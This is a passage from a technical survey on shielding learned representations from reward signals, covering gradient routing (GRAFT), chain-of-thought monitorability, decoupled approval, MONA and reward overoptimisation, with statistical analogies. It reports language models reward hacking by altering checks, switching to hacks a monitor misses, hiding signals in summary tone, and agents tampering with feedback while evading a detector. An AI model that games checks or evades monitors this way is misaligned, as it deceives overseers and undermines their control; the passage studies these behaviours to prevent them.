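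Removing the second loss also reduced the benefit of pretraining. The robots' average success rate was 98% with both losses, 92% without the second and 91% with no pretraining. A reward signal can therefore leave useful information out of a representation without removing any. A stop-gradient would not have helped these encoders, because they needed an additional training signal that depended on the image.

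### Which experiments concern reward

The experiments that used a block or a frozen encoder differed in what they kept away from the shared features and in whether reward could still reach those features.

| Study | What the protection stopped | Could reward still train the shared features? | Main problem prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driess and colleagues | Gradient from imitating movements | There was no reward | Poor instruction following |
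| Mammadov and colleagues | Gradient from reward | Only indirectly | Policies that the student could not carry out |
| Kachaev and colleagues | Gradient from predicting reward | Yes, through the actor | Collapse of training |
| Chu | Effect of the policy's changing features on the reward | Yes | An unsteady reward |

Of these four, only RAIL blocks the gradient from reward and then measures whether the representation still serves another purpose. It supports the analogy's central claim, that a downstream objective can make shared features less useful even when that objective is correct. But RAIL's designers knew exactly which information the encoder should exclude and had paired observations that could train it to do so. A language model has many uses, and its developers rarely have such a clear definition of what its features should contain.

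The measurements in language models give less reason for a complete block. Reinforcement learning usually changed the features less than supervised fine-tuning did, and changes in features did not reliably predict a loss of old skills. Du and colleagues also found that adding a few directions near the output reproduced most of the early gain, which suggests that blocking reward from the earlier layers might reduce performance only slightly in short training runs. Longer training, however, improved the reasoning itself, and that improvement may depend on changes in the layers that a block would protect.

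## Diverting only the updates flagged as reward hacking

Blocking every reward gradient protects a representation from reward hacking, but it also stops the representation from learning from honest successes. Gradient routing is more selective because it controls which weights each training example can update. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *Gradient Routing*. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it against reward hacking in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, with a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning).

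### Choosing which weights learn from each example

An ordinary stop-gradient blocks the same path for every example. In gradient routing, each example has its own mask, a set of numbers that multiply the gradient at chosen points in the network. A 1 lets the gradient through and a 0 blocks it. The masks don't affect the forward pass, so the whole network still helps produce the output.

Cloud and colleagues used this to remove unwanted abilities from language models. They added spare neurons, sent the updates from unwanted examples to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training.

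The labels did not have to cover every unwanted example. In one model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single internal dimension. After training, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also among the words most closely aligned with that dimension. Cloud and colleagues suggest an explanation they call absorption, in which features that form in the chosen region also help predict similar, unlabelled examples, leaving less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

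They also tried routing on a small reinforcement learning problem. An agent on a grid could reach two kinds of square, only one of which the designers wanted. The training program could tell the squares apart only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. Penalising the unwanted square under oversight taught the agent to avoid it there and seek it elsewhere. With routing, each episode with a known ending trained one of two modules, one for each kind of square, and the remaining episodes trained the whole network. The agent then used only the module for the wanted square, and did about as well with 5% oversight as the other methods did with 30%.

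### How GRAFT trains and removes an adapter

GRAFT adds two adapters of equal size, a keep adapter and a discard adapter, to every layer of a frozen language model. Ward and colleagues call these adapters "retain" and "forget". A monitor reads each of the model's attempts at a task and flags those in which it detects reward hacking.

Both adapters are active while the model attempts the tasks. An unflagged attempt updates both, while a flagged attempt updates only the discard adapter, at double strength. When training ends, the developer removes the discard adapter and deploys the frozen model with the keep adapter.

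The doubling keeps the total amount of reinforcement the same. Let g₁ and g₂ be an attempt's gradients for the keep and discard adapters. A small step raises the log probability of a rewarded attempt roughly in proportion to

Unflagged: |g₁|² + |g₂|²

Flagged: 2|g₂|²

These are equal if the two gradients are about the same size. Without the doubling, a flagged hack would get about half as much reinforcement as an unflagged one, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

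GRAFT also changes how the training algorithm compares attempts. It builds on GRPO, which reinforces an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average for the same prompt. Suppose that, of four attempts at a prompt, two flagged hacks and an honest solution each earn 1, and a failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so before rescaling the honest solution gets +0.25 and the failure gets −0.75. The keep adapter learns only from these two attempts, so training would discourage the failure much more strongly than it reinforced the honest solution. GRAFT therefore averages over only the unflagged attempts, which gives +0.5 and −0.5.

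The keep adapter has to work alone after training, but nothing so far has trained it to do so. GRAFT therefore adds anchor training, in which the model is trained with only the keep adapter switched on, ideally on related tasks that offer no opportunity to hack.

### Why the monitor stays out of the reward

The usual way to use a monitor is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every attempt it flags. One of Ward and colleagues' small test environments shows how this can go wrong. The model gets a reward of 1 for answering a simple question correctly and, on some questions, another 0.1 for adding any of four filler words. The monitor detects three of the four words, and the researchers subtracted 10 from the reward of each flagged attempt.

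| Answer | Reward | Reward with penalty | What GRAFT updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | Both adapters |
| Correct, with a detectable filler word | 1.1 | −8.9 | Discard adapter only |
| Correct, with the undetectable filler word | 1.1 | 1.1 | Both adapters |

The penalty makes the undetectable word the best choice, and a larger penalty would not change this. Under GRAFT, the detectable and undetectable words earn the same reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to the one the monitor misses.

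Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes the general argument that breaking a rule raises net expected reward whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. More training can reduce that chance by making the model better at evading the monitor.

### Results with an 8-billion-parameter model

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, which had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned its answer together with the code that checks it and earned the full reward if the answer passed, so it could cheat by altering the check or the problem. The monitor detected one of three kinds of cheating. Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples, after which it hacked on 4.7% of attempts. They used this version as the base for every comparison.

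Reinforcement learning with no safeguard taught the model to hack on most attempts. A penalty eliminated the hacks a monitor could detect, but the model then cheated on about 26% of attempts in another way that the monitor did not detect. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

With GRAFT, the model hacked on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. Removing the discard adapter reduced this to 1.6%. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the base model in a version of the task where cheating was impossible.

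To isolate the effect of routing, the researchers trained a comparison model with the same two adapters and the same anchor training, but let every attempt update both adapters. After they removed one adapter, this model solved as many problems as the GRAFT model but still hacked on about 22% of attempts. A model given only the anchor training did not learn to hack, but its task performance improved only slightly.

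GRAFT's advantage depended on the setting. A much simpler method did equally well when only half the prompts allowed cheating. This method instructs the model to cheat during training, so that the cheating becomes tied to the instruction, and drops the instruction afterwards.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how routing handles hacks that the monitor misses, because hardly any occurred. The model learned the detectable kind first, and since that kind already earned the full reward, learning another could not have earned more.

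### Smaller and larger tests

Ward and colleagues trained a model with 135 million parameters in six small environments, where undetected hacks were more common. Penalising flagged attempts, or leaving them out of training, produced models that hacked almost entirely in undetectable ways. GRAFT had the lowest hacking rates of the methods tested and still improved on the base model's performance, but models trained with it often learned the intended task less well than models trained with penalties.

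This may be partly because unflagged honest attempts train both adapters, so removing the discard adapter can remove useful skills. Without anchor training, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six environments and below the base model's in one other. The researchers had trouble designing separate hack-free tasks for such a small model, so they anchored on the original tasks and penalised flagged attempts. The monitor therefore did affect the reward for a fifth of the attempts.

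GRAFT also fails if the model never behaves honestly during training. In one variant of a sorting task, the model tried to cheat on every prompt, including those where cheating earned nothing. It therefore produced no correct answers for GRAFT to reinforce, and a penalty worked slightly better than GRAFT.

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the hacks, leaving hacks in about 44% of the unlabelled sessions. They then gave the models 99 new tasks with an instruction to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of tasks, and the two adapters without routing cheated on about 80%.

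Ward and colleagues note that ignoring a user's instruction may not be desirable and present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can suppress a tendency. Without the instruction, most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the two adapters without routing solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run.

The researchers deliberately chose reinforcement learning environments where penalties backfire, so the results do not show how often this happens in practice. The monitors in those environments followed simple rules. A commercial developer would be more likely to use a language model as a judge, which might make different mistakes.

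### Mixtures with uncertain class labels

Astronomers have a similar problem with type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness they use to measure cosmic distances. Other kinds of explosion contaminate the samples, and astronomers have no reliable model of them. New surveys will be able to confirm the type of only about 1% of the objects they find. Autenrieth, Karchev and colleagues (2026) developed a method for such data in *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels*.

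Let y be the measurements that the main analysis uses, such as brightness, and x any further measurements that help only with classification. In a full Bayesian analysis, the probability that an object belongs to class k is

P(class k | x, y) = πₖ pₖ(y) hₖ(x|y) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(y) hⱼ(x|y)

Here πₖ is the share of objects in class k, and pₖ and hₖ are the models of y and x for that class. The sum in the denominator covers every class, so a bad model of the contaminants distorts the probabilities for the type Ia supernovae too. The contaminants can also distort the estimates of the cosmological parameters directly, because those parameters appear in the contaminants' likelihood.

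Autenrieth and colleagues block each route separately. They first replace the model's class probabilities with fixed ones, usually from a classifier trained on labelled objects. This is a cut, because the main analysis can no longer influence the classification. They then drop the likelihood of every object assigned to a suspect class. To account for uncertainty in the labels, they draw a random set of labels from the fixed probabilities, fit the trusted model to the objects labelled as trusted, and average the results over many draws. Plummer's multiple imputation works similarly.

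In a simulation with 5,000 observations, the analyst's model assumed that three classes shared the same mean. The two trusted classes had a mean of 0, but the suspect class had a skewed distribution with a mean of 1. One label in ten was known. The full posterior for the mean was well away from 0. Even if every label had been known, the misspecified class would still have pulled the estimate to 0.11. With both interventions and a suitable classifier, the posterior was centred near 0.

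A suitable classifier is calibrated given y, meaning that among objects with the same y, the average probability it assigns to each class equals that class's true share. Autenrieth and colleagues prove that with such a classifier, the method has the same large-sample target as an analysis with the true labels. Calibration matters more than accuracy for this purpose. In the simulation, a classifier that used only x was right 66% of the time but gave a biased mean, while one that used only y gave an unbiased mean despite being right 55% of the time.

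The researchers also tested the method on a simulated survey in which a third of the objects were contaminants. It recovered the correct cosmological parameters with either of two classifiers, though the result was about 20% less precise with the one that ignored x.

### Separating examples and separating modules

GRAFT's mask and the second intervention both keep suspect examples from informing trusted parameters. The second intervention, a statistical method, leaves those examples out, while GRAFT uses them to train an adapter that it later removes. In both methods, an example that passes as trusted can still change the trusted parameters.

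A cut instead separates whole modules, so missing labels cannot weaken it. In the earlier offset example, it excluded all 1,000 biased observations from the estimate of φ without anyone having to judge them individually. But if half the observations had been sound, the cut would have lost their information about φ. Its counterpart in a neural network likewise keeps legitimate successes out of the protected weights along with the hacks.

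### When suspect examples go unlabelled

In the statistical method, the outcome depends on whether the classifier can make up for the missing labels. Suppose an astronomer has 80 unlabelled supernovae, of which 60 are type Ia and 20 are contaminants, and each group contains 15 bright ones. The astronomer wants to know the share of type Ia supernovae that are bright, which is 15 out of 60, or 25%.

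| Treatment of the unlabelled objects | Dim objects kept | Bright objects kept | Estimated share bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 50 | 30 | 37.5% |
| Keep each with probability 0.75 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 37.5% |
| Keep dim ones with probability 0.9, bright ones with probability 0.5 | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| Keep dim ones with probability 0.9, all bright ones | 45 | 30 | 40% |

The second row uses a probability equal to the correct overall share of type Ia supernovae, which does not help because it ignores brightness. The probabilities in the third row are calibrated given brightness, and using them removes the bias even though they cannot identify any individual contaminant. The classifier in the last row was trained on labels that included no bright contaminants, and the estimate is worse than with no correction.

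GRAFT's monitors never flag some kinds of hack, a gap like the one in the last row. This helps explain why leaving out the flagged attempts failed in the six small environments. Routing can do better because the discard adapter is also active when the model produces an undetected hack.

A simplified model shows how. Let a and b be the contributions of the keep and discard adapters to a tendency to hack. Both start at zero, and each rewarded hack moves their sum towards 1 by an amount proportional to the remaining gap, 1 − (a + b). If the monitor flags a share q of the hacks, the adapters learn at these rates:

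Keep adapter: (1 − q) × gap

Discard adapter: (1 − q) × gap + 2q × gap = (1 + q) × gap

The gap closes at the same speed for every value of q, and training ends with a = (1 − q)/2. Honest skill grows equally in both adapters because the monitor flags none of the updates that produce it. The table shows what remains in the deployed model when the monitor flags half the hacks.

| Method | Hacking tendency | Honest skill |
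|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| Leaving out flagged hacks | 1 | 1 |
| Two adapters without routing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routing | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Routing with anchor training on honest examples | 0.25 | 1 |
| Blocking all reward gradients | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out half the hacks only slows the learning, because the model eventually learns the same tendency from the other half. Routing leaves a quarter of the tendency in place, so it doesn't fully explain GRAFT's near-zero rates.

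Ward and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. The model may settle on detected hacks and never try undetected ones, as in the Qwen3-8B experiment. The discard adapter may learn to hack from flagged examples first, which closes the gap before undetected hacks can train the keep adapter. Or absorption may send more than half of each undetected hack's update to the discard adapter. They consider their evidence for absorption weak because gradient sizes did not clearly differ between the adapters in exploratory runs.

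The evidence for absorption is stronger when models learn from fixed text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English and Spanish stories and used routing to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens (words and word fragments) had no label. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Unlabelled Spanish text also produced its largest relative updates in the weights set aside for Spanish.

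Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a smaller benefit in an 800-million-parameter model that learned specialist subjects such as virology. They labelled half the training data and then removed the subjects. With routing, the model still predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and separately trained adapters. They had not confirmed that absorption caused the benefit.

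In both studies the labels were missing at random, so the labelled examples resembled the unlabelled ones. Ward and colleagues imitated this by making their monitors miss some detectable hacks at random. GRAFT led to less hacking than penalties did, even when the monitors caught only a tenth of the detectable hacks.

Systematic gaps in detection are more dangerous, because the discard adapter can absorb an undetected hack only if that hack resembles the detected ones. In the simplified model, a hack that depends on entirely different features would keep half its strength, as if there were no routing. Similarly, when Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in an arithmetic task, one of the small environments, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time.

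## Where the analogy with propensity scores fails

The argument for shielding a representation from reward borrows its logic from the propensity score. Treatment records are good evidence about who received a treatment, the outcome model is often wrong, and a cut stops the outcomes from changing the score. For the same reasoning to work in a neural network, five premises have to hold:

1. The representation has its own evidence about the right answer, apart from the reward.
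2. The reward is less trustworthy than that evidence.
3. Reward can reach the representation only through the gradient that the developer blocks.
4. The protected representation contains everything the task needs.
5. The harm that reward does is harm to the representation.

None of these holds for every AI system, and some are less secure than they look even in statistics.

### Evidence apart from the reward

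Treatment records supply the upstream evidence for a propensity score. If the upstream data z contained no information about φ, p(φ|z) would equal the prior, and a cut would keep that prior as the distribution of φ, however informative the outcomes were.

Language models have an enormous amount of upstream data, but most of it doesn't show how the model itself should answer. Training on text teaches a model to predict what a writer would say next, whether that writer is kind or cruel, right or wrong. The model can learn what many different people value this way, but the loss doesn't determine which of those values should guide its answers.

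A variant of the two-input example shows what a stop-gradient does in this situation. The encoder again computes h = φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂, and the head predicts the reward, x₁ + x₂, as ηh, but x₂ is now zero in all the upstream data. For example, x₂ could represent whether an answer respects a patient's wishes, in a model trained only on laboratory reports. The upstream error is then (φ₁ − 1)², which does not depend on φ₂.

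With a stop-gradient, φ₂ keeps its random starting value, c. The best possible head has an error of

(1 − c)² / (1 + c²)

The downstream error is 1 if c is 0, and 2 if c is −1. Joint training reaches φ = (1, 1) and η = 1, where both errors are zero. The feedback doesn't harm the upstream task, because that task never used φ₂. Blocking the feedback leaves the value of φ₂ to chance.

The premise does hold in some systems. Mammadov and colleagues used paired observations, which are direct evidence of what both teacher and student can see, much as treatment records are direct evidence of who received a drug.

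For language models, the best defence of the premise is that a representation only has to encode the facts of a situation, such as what the user asked for and who might get hurt, and the reward can teach a separate head how to weigh them. Expected utility theory separates beliefs from desires in the same way. The defence is persuasive for facts that people often write about. It is less so for distinctions that matter a great deal to people but hardly affect which word comes next, because training an encoder to predict text does little to make it preserve them.

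### When the reward is the better evidence

In the offset example, the 100 observations z were reliable and the 1,000 observations w were biased. Suppose instead that z comes from an instrument that reads 1 too low and w is accurate. The true φ is now 1 and the true offset is 0. The sample means are still 0 and 1, so the analyst gets the same posteriors as before.

| Method | Estimate of φ | Error if w is biased | Error if z is biased |
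|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.524 |
| Cut posterior | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If z is biased, the cut estimate is wrong by ten of its own standard deviations. The analyst can't tell from the data which instrument is at fault. The cut has lower expected squared error only if the probability that w is the faulty one exceeds about 76%, so by that criterion an analyst who suspects both equally should not cut.

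Pretraining can itself be the source of error. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites an earlier finding that networks trained to recognise pneumonia in X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. Suppose an encoder has learned to represent those tokens instead of the lungs, and the only evidence of this error is that doctors keep preferring other diagnoses. Preventing the doctors' preferences from changing the encoder would preserve the error.

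Reward models often deserve less trust than the features beneath them. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, list response length, sycophancy and discrimination among the irrelevant cues that these models exploit. But how much trust a reward model deserves depends on the particular model and the people or programs that supplied its labels. A signal does not deserve less trust merely because it comes at the end of training.

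A defender of the cut can accept these points. Liu and Goudie advised making whichever module is more suspect the child. A developer with careful labels from doctors could add them to the upstream loss and block only the cheaper ratings from a crowd or an automated judge. The developer would then decide separately whether to trust each source of feedback, instead of applying one premise to all of them.

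### Routes around the blocked gradient

In a cut model, the outcomes cannot affect the propensity score through the likelihood, but they can still affect it through the analyst's choice of model. Suppose an analyst tries ten treatment models, cuts the feedback in each and reports the one that shows the largest benefit. If the drug is useless and the ten estimates are independent, the largest will on average be 1.54 standard errors above zero. Estimates from the same patients would be strongly correlated, which makes the bias smaller. A cut in the software does not prevent this selection, whereas Rubin's rule does, because it requires researchers to finish the design before they see any outcomes.

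Reward has several such routes into a neural network. One is the data that a policy generates, which affected the encoders in RAIL despite the stop-gradient. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show how this works when a developer penalises a model for an unwanted concept. A probe reads the model's activations and gives each response a score for the concept. The gradient of the expected penalty is the sum of two terms:

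- one that makes responses with high scores less probable;
- one that changes the activations, and so the score, of a given response.

A stop-gradient treats the score as a constant, which removes only the second term. The first term still changes the model's weights, including those that compute the activations.

Another route runs through written reasoning. Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats it as an intermediate representation, which a model learns because it helps to produce the output. Developers want this text to stay informative so that a monitor can spot bad behaviour in it. They may therefore apply reward only to the answer and mask the reasoning, which leaves out the first term of the usual gradient:

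E[R(answer) × ∇log p(reasoning)] + E[R(answer) × ∇log p(answer | reasoning)]

The second term still changes the reasoning if the same weights produce both texts. Researchers call this feedback spillover.

Suppose 80% of a model's chains of thought and 50% of its answers include an admission that it took a shortcut. The developer penalises admissions in the answers until only 5% contain one. If a single weight controls admissions in both places, training divides their odds by 19 in each. The rate in the chains of thought then falls from 80% to 17%, though the model may take the shortcut as often as before.

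Spillover can also be useful. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, although monitorability sometimes fell as ability rose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a way to restore lost monitorability by training the chain of thought to retain as much information as possible about the output, while limiting how far the link between the two can change. The training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately degraded, including some trained against a monitor.

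Intended separations can also fail by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic trained against the chain of thought of its model Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood counts this as at least the second independent incident in which Anthropic exposed a model's reasoning to the training signal.

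Information about the reward can also reach the encoder through developers when they choose between versions of a model by score, as the analyst did with the ten treatment models. Suppose a team trains 20 encoders without any reward and deploys the one whose policy gets the most reward. This choice can carry at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits from the reward to the encoder. That is far less than thousands of gradient steps could carry, but it adds up if the team repeats the process.

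Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares rewards that act through weights, through selection and through prompts. For best-of-n selection, Wahi uses a known limit on how far the selected outputs can move from the original ones. Their KL divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.8 for n = 16. A small divergence does not guarantee safety, because a small shift can concentrate on a single exploit. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favourite vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects did not change.

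The premise is therefore false if taken literally. Blocking the direct gradient can still be worthwhile if that gradient would cause most of the damage, and some evidence suggests it would. RAIL's encoders stayed useful although reward still influenced them indirectly. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on reward hacking, letting the gradient flow through the probe's score made the original probe much less reliable, even when training had suppressed the hacking. The original probe remained largely reliable when that gradient was blocked. A newly fitted linear probe could usually detect the concept in either case, so the direct gradient had mostly moved the information rather than destroyed it.

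### Removing an incentive instead of a gradient

A stop-gradient limits which weights a reward can change, but it doesn't alter what a policy gains from bad behaviour. If pressing a button inflates the reward, a policy that runs on a frozen encoder can still learn to press it. Other methods leave every gradient in place and change which behaviour is rewarded.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that can interfere with their own feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. The rating covers the action's long-term consequences, so training can ignore later rewards.

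Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any rating the agent receives. In ordinary training, the agent sees a rating of 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time adds an average of 5 to the rating of either action. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so the agent learns to work.

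The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the honest rating of the queried action k, and c the corruption. The expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The last factor is zero for any policy, so the corruption disappears on average. The equation depends on c being independent of k. If tampering instead persuaded the supervisor to give ten extra points only to tampering, the average ratings in the example would be 1 for working and 5 for tampering, and the method would fail.

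Uesato and colleagues tested it in a three-dimensional simulation where agents collect apples. The simulation stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agents can move. The table shows the results for one task.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, penalised by a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
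| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the detector learned to avoid detection by moving the blocks a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from using approval and ignoring later rewards, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. Results were similar with a second learning algorithm, with 26% tampering under ordinary approval and 12% under decoupled approval. The ratings came from a network trained on secure rewards, so they were probably better than those a human supervisor could provide.

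Path-specific objectives generalise this idea. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses them to protect "delicate state", a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent maximises only the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate state. To calculate this, the designer replaces the delicate state with the values it would have had under some default behaviour.

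In their illustration, an agent earns 1 for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 by a short one, but a person is standing on the short path. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific calculation treats the person as still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

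This resembles a cut because it fixes the distribution of one quantity without regard to the reward, then works out the rest given that quantity. But the protected quantity is part of the world, and reward still trains all the agent's weights. Decoupled approval is a special case, as is learning a model of a user's preferences and then freezing it.

A system can still cause an effect after its incentive to do so is removed. The same researchers simulated a group of recommendation systems in which the best performers periodically replaced the worst. When the researchers scored the systems as if recommendations had not changed users' tastes, those tastes drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

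Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to language models in *MONA*. Their method trains each step on its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, without passing later rewards back to earlier steps. They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, unlike an ordinary agent.

In one experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. The monitor found almost nothing, yet changing an applicant's nationality greatly reduced the model's accuracy. When the model was trained with MONA instead,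 changing the nationality had little effect on its accuracy.

A further test replaced the forecast with the actual result of passing the summary to a frozen copy of the decision maker. The hidden signals came back because flattering or doubtful wording still influenced the frozen copy's decisions. The summary writer had learned to exploit the frozen copy even though no gradient had changed it. A policy that supplies the inputs to a frozen encoder could learn to exploit the encoder in the same way.

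### What the protected features leave out

Because of its balancing property, the true propensity score contains all the information needed to remove confounding by the measured covariates, even though it may predict outcomes badly. Learned features have no such guarantee. Cutting feedback has a drawback even for propensity scores, because it discards information in the outcomes about which covariates to include.

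The worst case is an encoder that gives identical features to situations that call for different actions. If one of two such situations makes up 70% of cases, no policy built on those features can be right more than 70% of the time, however much reward data it has. Mammadov and colleagues point out more generally that a student copying a teacher will make some error whenever two states look the same to the student but the teacher treats them differently. The error can grow over a long task, because each wrong action may lead the student further from the situations it trained on. The frozen robot model that scored 0% is an extreme example of missing features.

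However, encouraging evidence suggests that networks often learn more than they use. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small image classifiers on pictures whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half showed something harder to classify. In some versions, the two halves always agreed in training, so the digit alone was enough to get every answer right. These classifiers scored 0% on test pictures whose halves disagreed, because they had relied entirely on the digit.

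The researchers then fitted a new linear classifier to the features, using data in which the halves were unrelated. It accurately identified the bottom half when that half showed a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress, but was much less accurate for cars and trucks, the hardest pair. If the halves disagreed in as few as 1% of the training pictures, it identified even cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on them alone.

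*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) supports this by comparing training methods. A method designed to perform well on every group in the data clearly beat ordinary training. But refitting the last layer of both networks removed most of that advantage, so their features were of similar quality.

A developer can therefore test this premise before blocking the reward from the encoder, by fitting a new readout to the existing features with a small set of trusted labels. If the readout works well, the reward does not need to reach the encoder for that task. If it fails, the missing information has to come from another source, such as further upstream training or an adapter. The test covers only the tasks that the developer thinks of, which is a serious limit for a model with many uses. Another limit is that the supporting evidence comes from image classifiers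 with clearly defined right answers.

### Reward hacking with intact features

A wider encoder can keep accuracy, x₁, and length, x₂, as separate features, which removes the conflict in the original two-input example. The head then predicts the reward as η₁x₁ + η₂x₂, with η₁ = η₂ = 1. Because the head makes no errors, the reward's gradient on the encoder is zero, so a stop-gradient has no effect.

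Suppose a policy now trains against this head. Raters like length, but padding makes an answer slightly worse, so the true quality is x₁ − x₂/4. The policy has four units of effort. One unit of accuracy takes four units of effort, and one unit of length takes one.

| Use of effort | Accuracy | Length | Predicted reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half on each | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
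| All on length | 0 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

A policy that maximises the predicted reward increases only length, and quality falls below its starting level, even though the encoder represents both features perfectly throughout.

Unmeasured confounding has the same effect on a propensity score. In the hospital example, suppose nobody recorded how ill the patients were. Half of them received the drug, so everyone's score, given the recorded information, is 0.5. We can estimate this score correctly from the treatment records alone, but the helpful drug still looks dangerous. No cut can repair this, because the error comes from missing information. A reward that omits part of what people want lacks information in a similar way.

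The cleanest evidence that this happens in AI comes from best-of-n selection, which leaves every weight unchanged. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. On difficult reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps explain the pattern. A model produces a good answer with probability 0.49, a mediocre one with probability 0.49 and a bad one with probability 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, but it gives the rare bad answer the highest score. Best-of-n selection then gives the following results.

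| Answers to choose from | Chance of choosing the bad answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Selecting from a few answers mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, but when there are many, the bad answer nearly always appears among them and is selected. Khalaf and colleagues derive conditions under which this decline in quality is inevitable, and offer a method for choosing how hard to optimise. But Wahi notes that selection does no harm when a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, because the ranking is still correct.

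Training against a fixed reward gives a similar curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical questions, using a cheap language model as the judge to score each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model on separate questions. For an eight-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

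The stronger judge can be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose. Randomly omitting some criteria at each training step reduced the decline. With about half omitted, the stronger judge's score for science was 7 points higher late in training. The method changes the reward but does not restrict the features.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a larger loss in a model trained for legal reasoning. The model's reward rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. It failed 141 questions that it had previously answered correctly and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. Neither this study nor the one on medical questions separates damage to the features from a change in how the model used them, because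 training could alter both.

Other work does separate faults in the features from faults in the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. It was right only 38.4% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, about as well as one trained on balanced data. Its features for birds were good, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Retraining only that layer on a small balanced set largely fixed the problem in networks of this kind.

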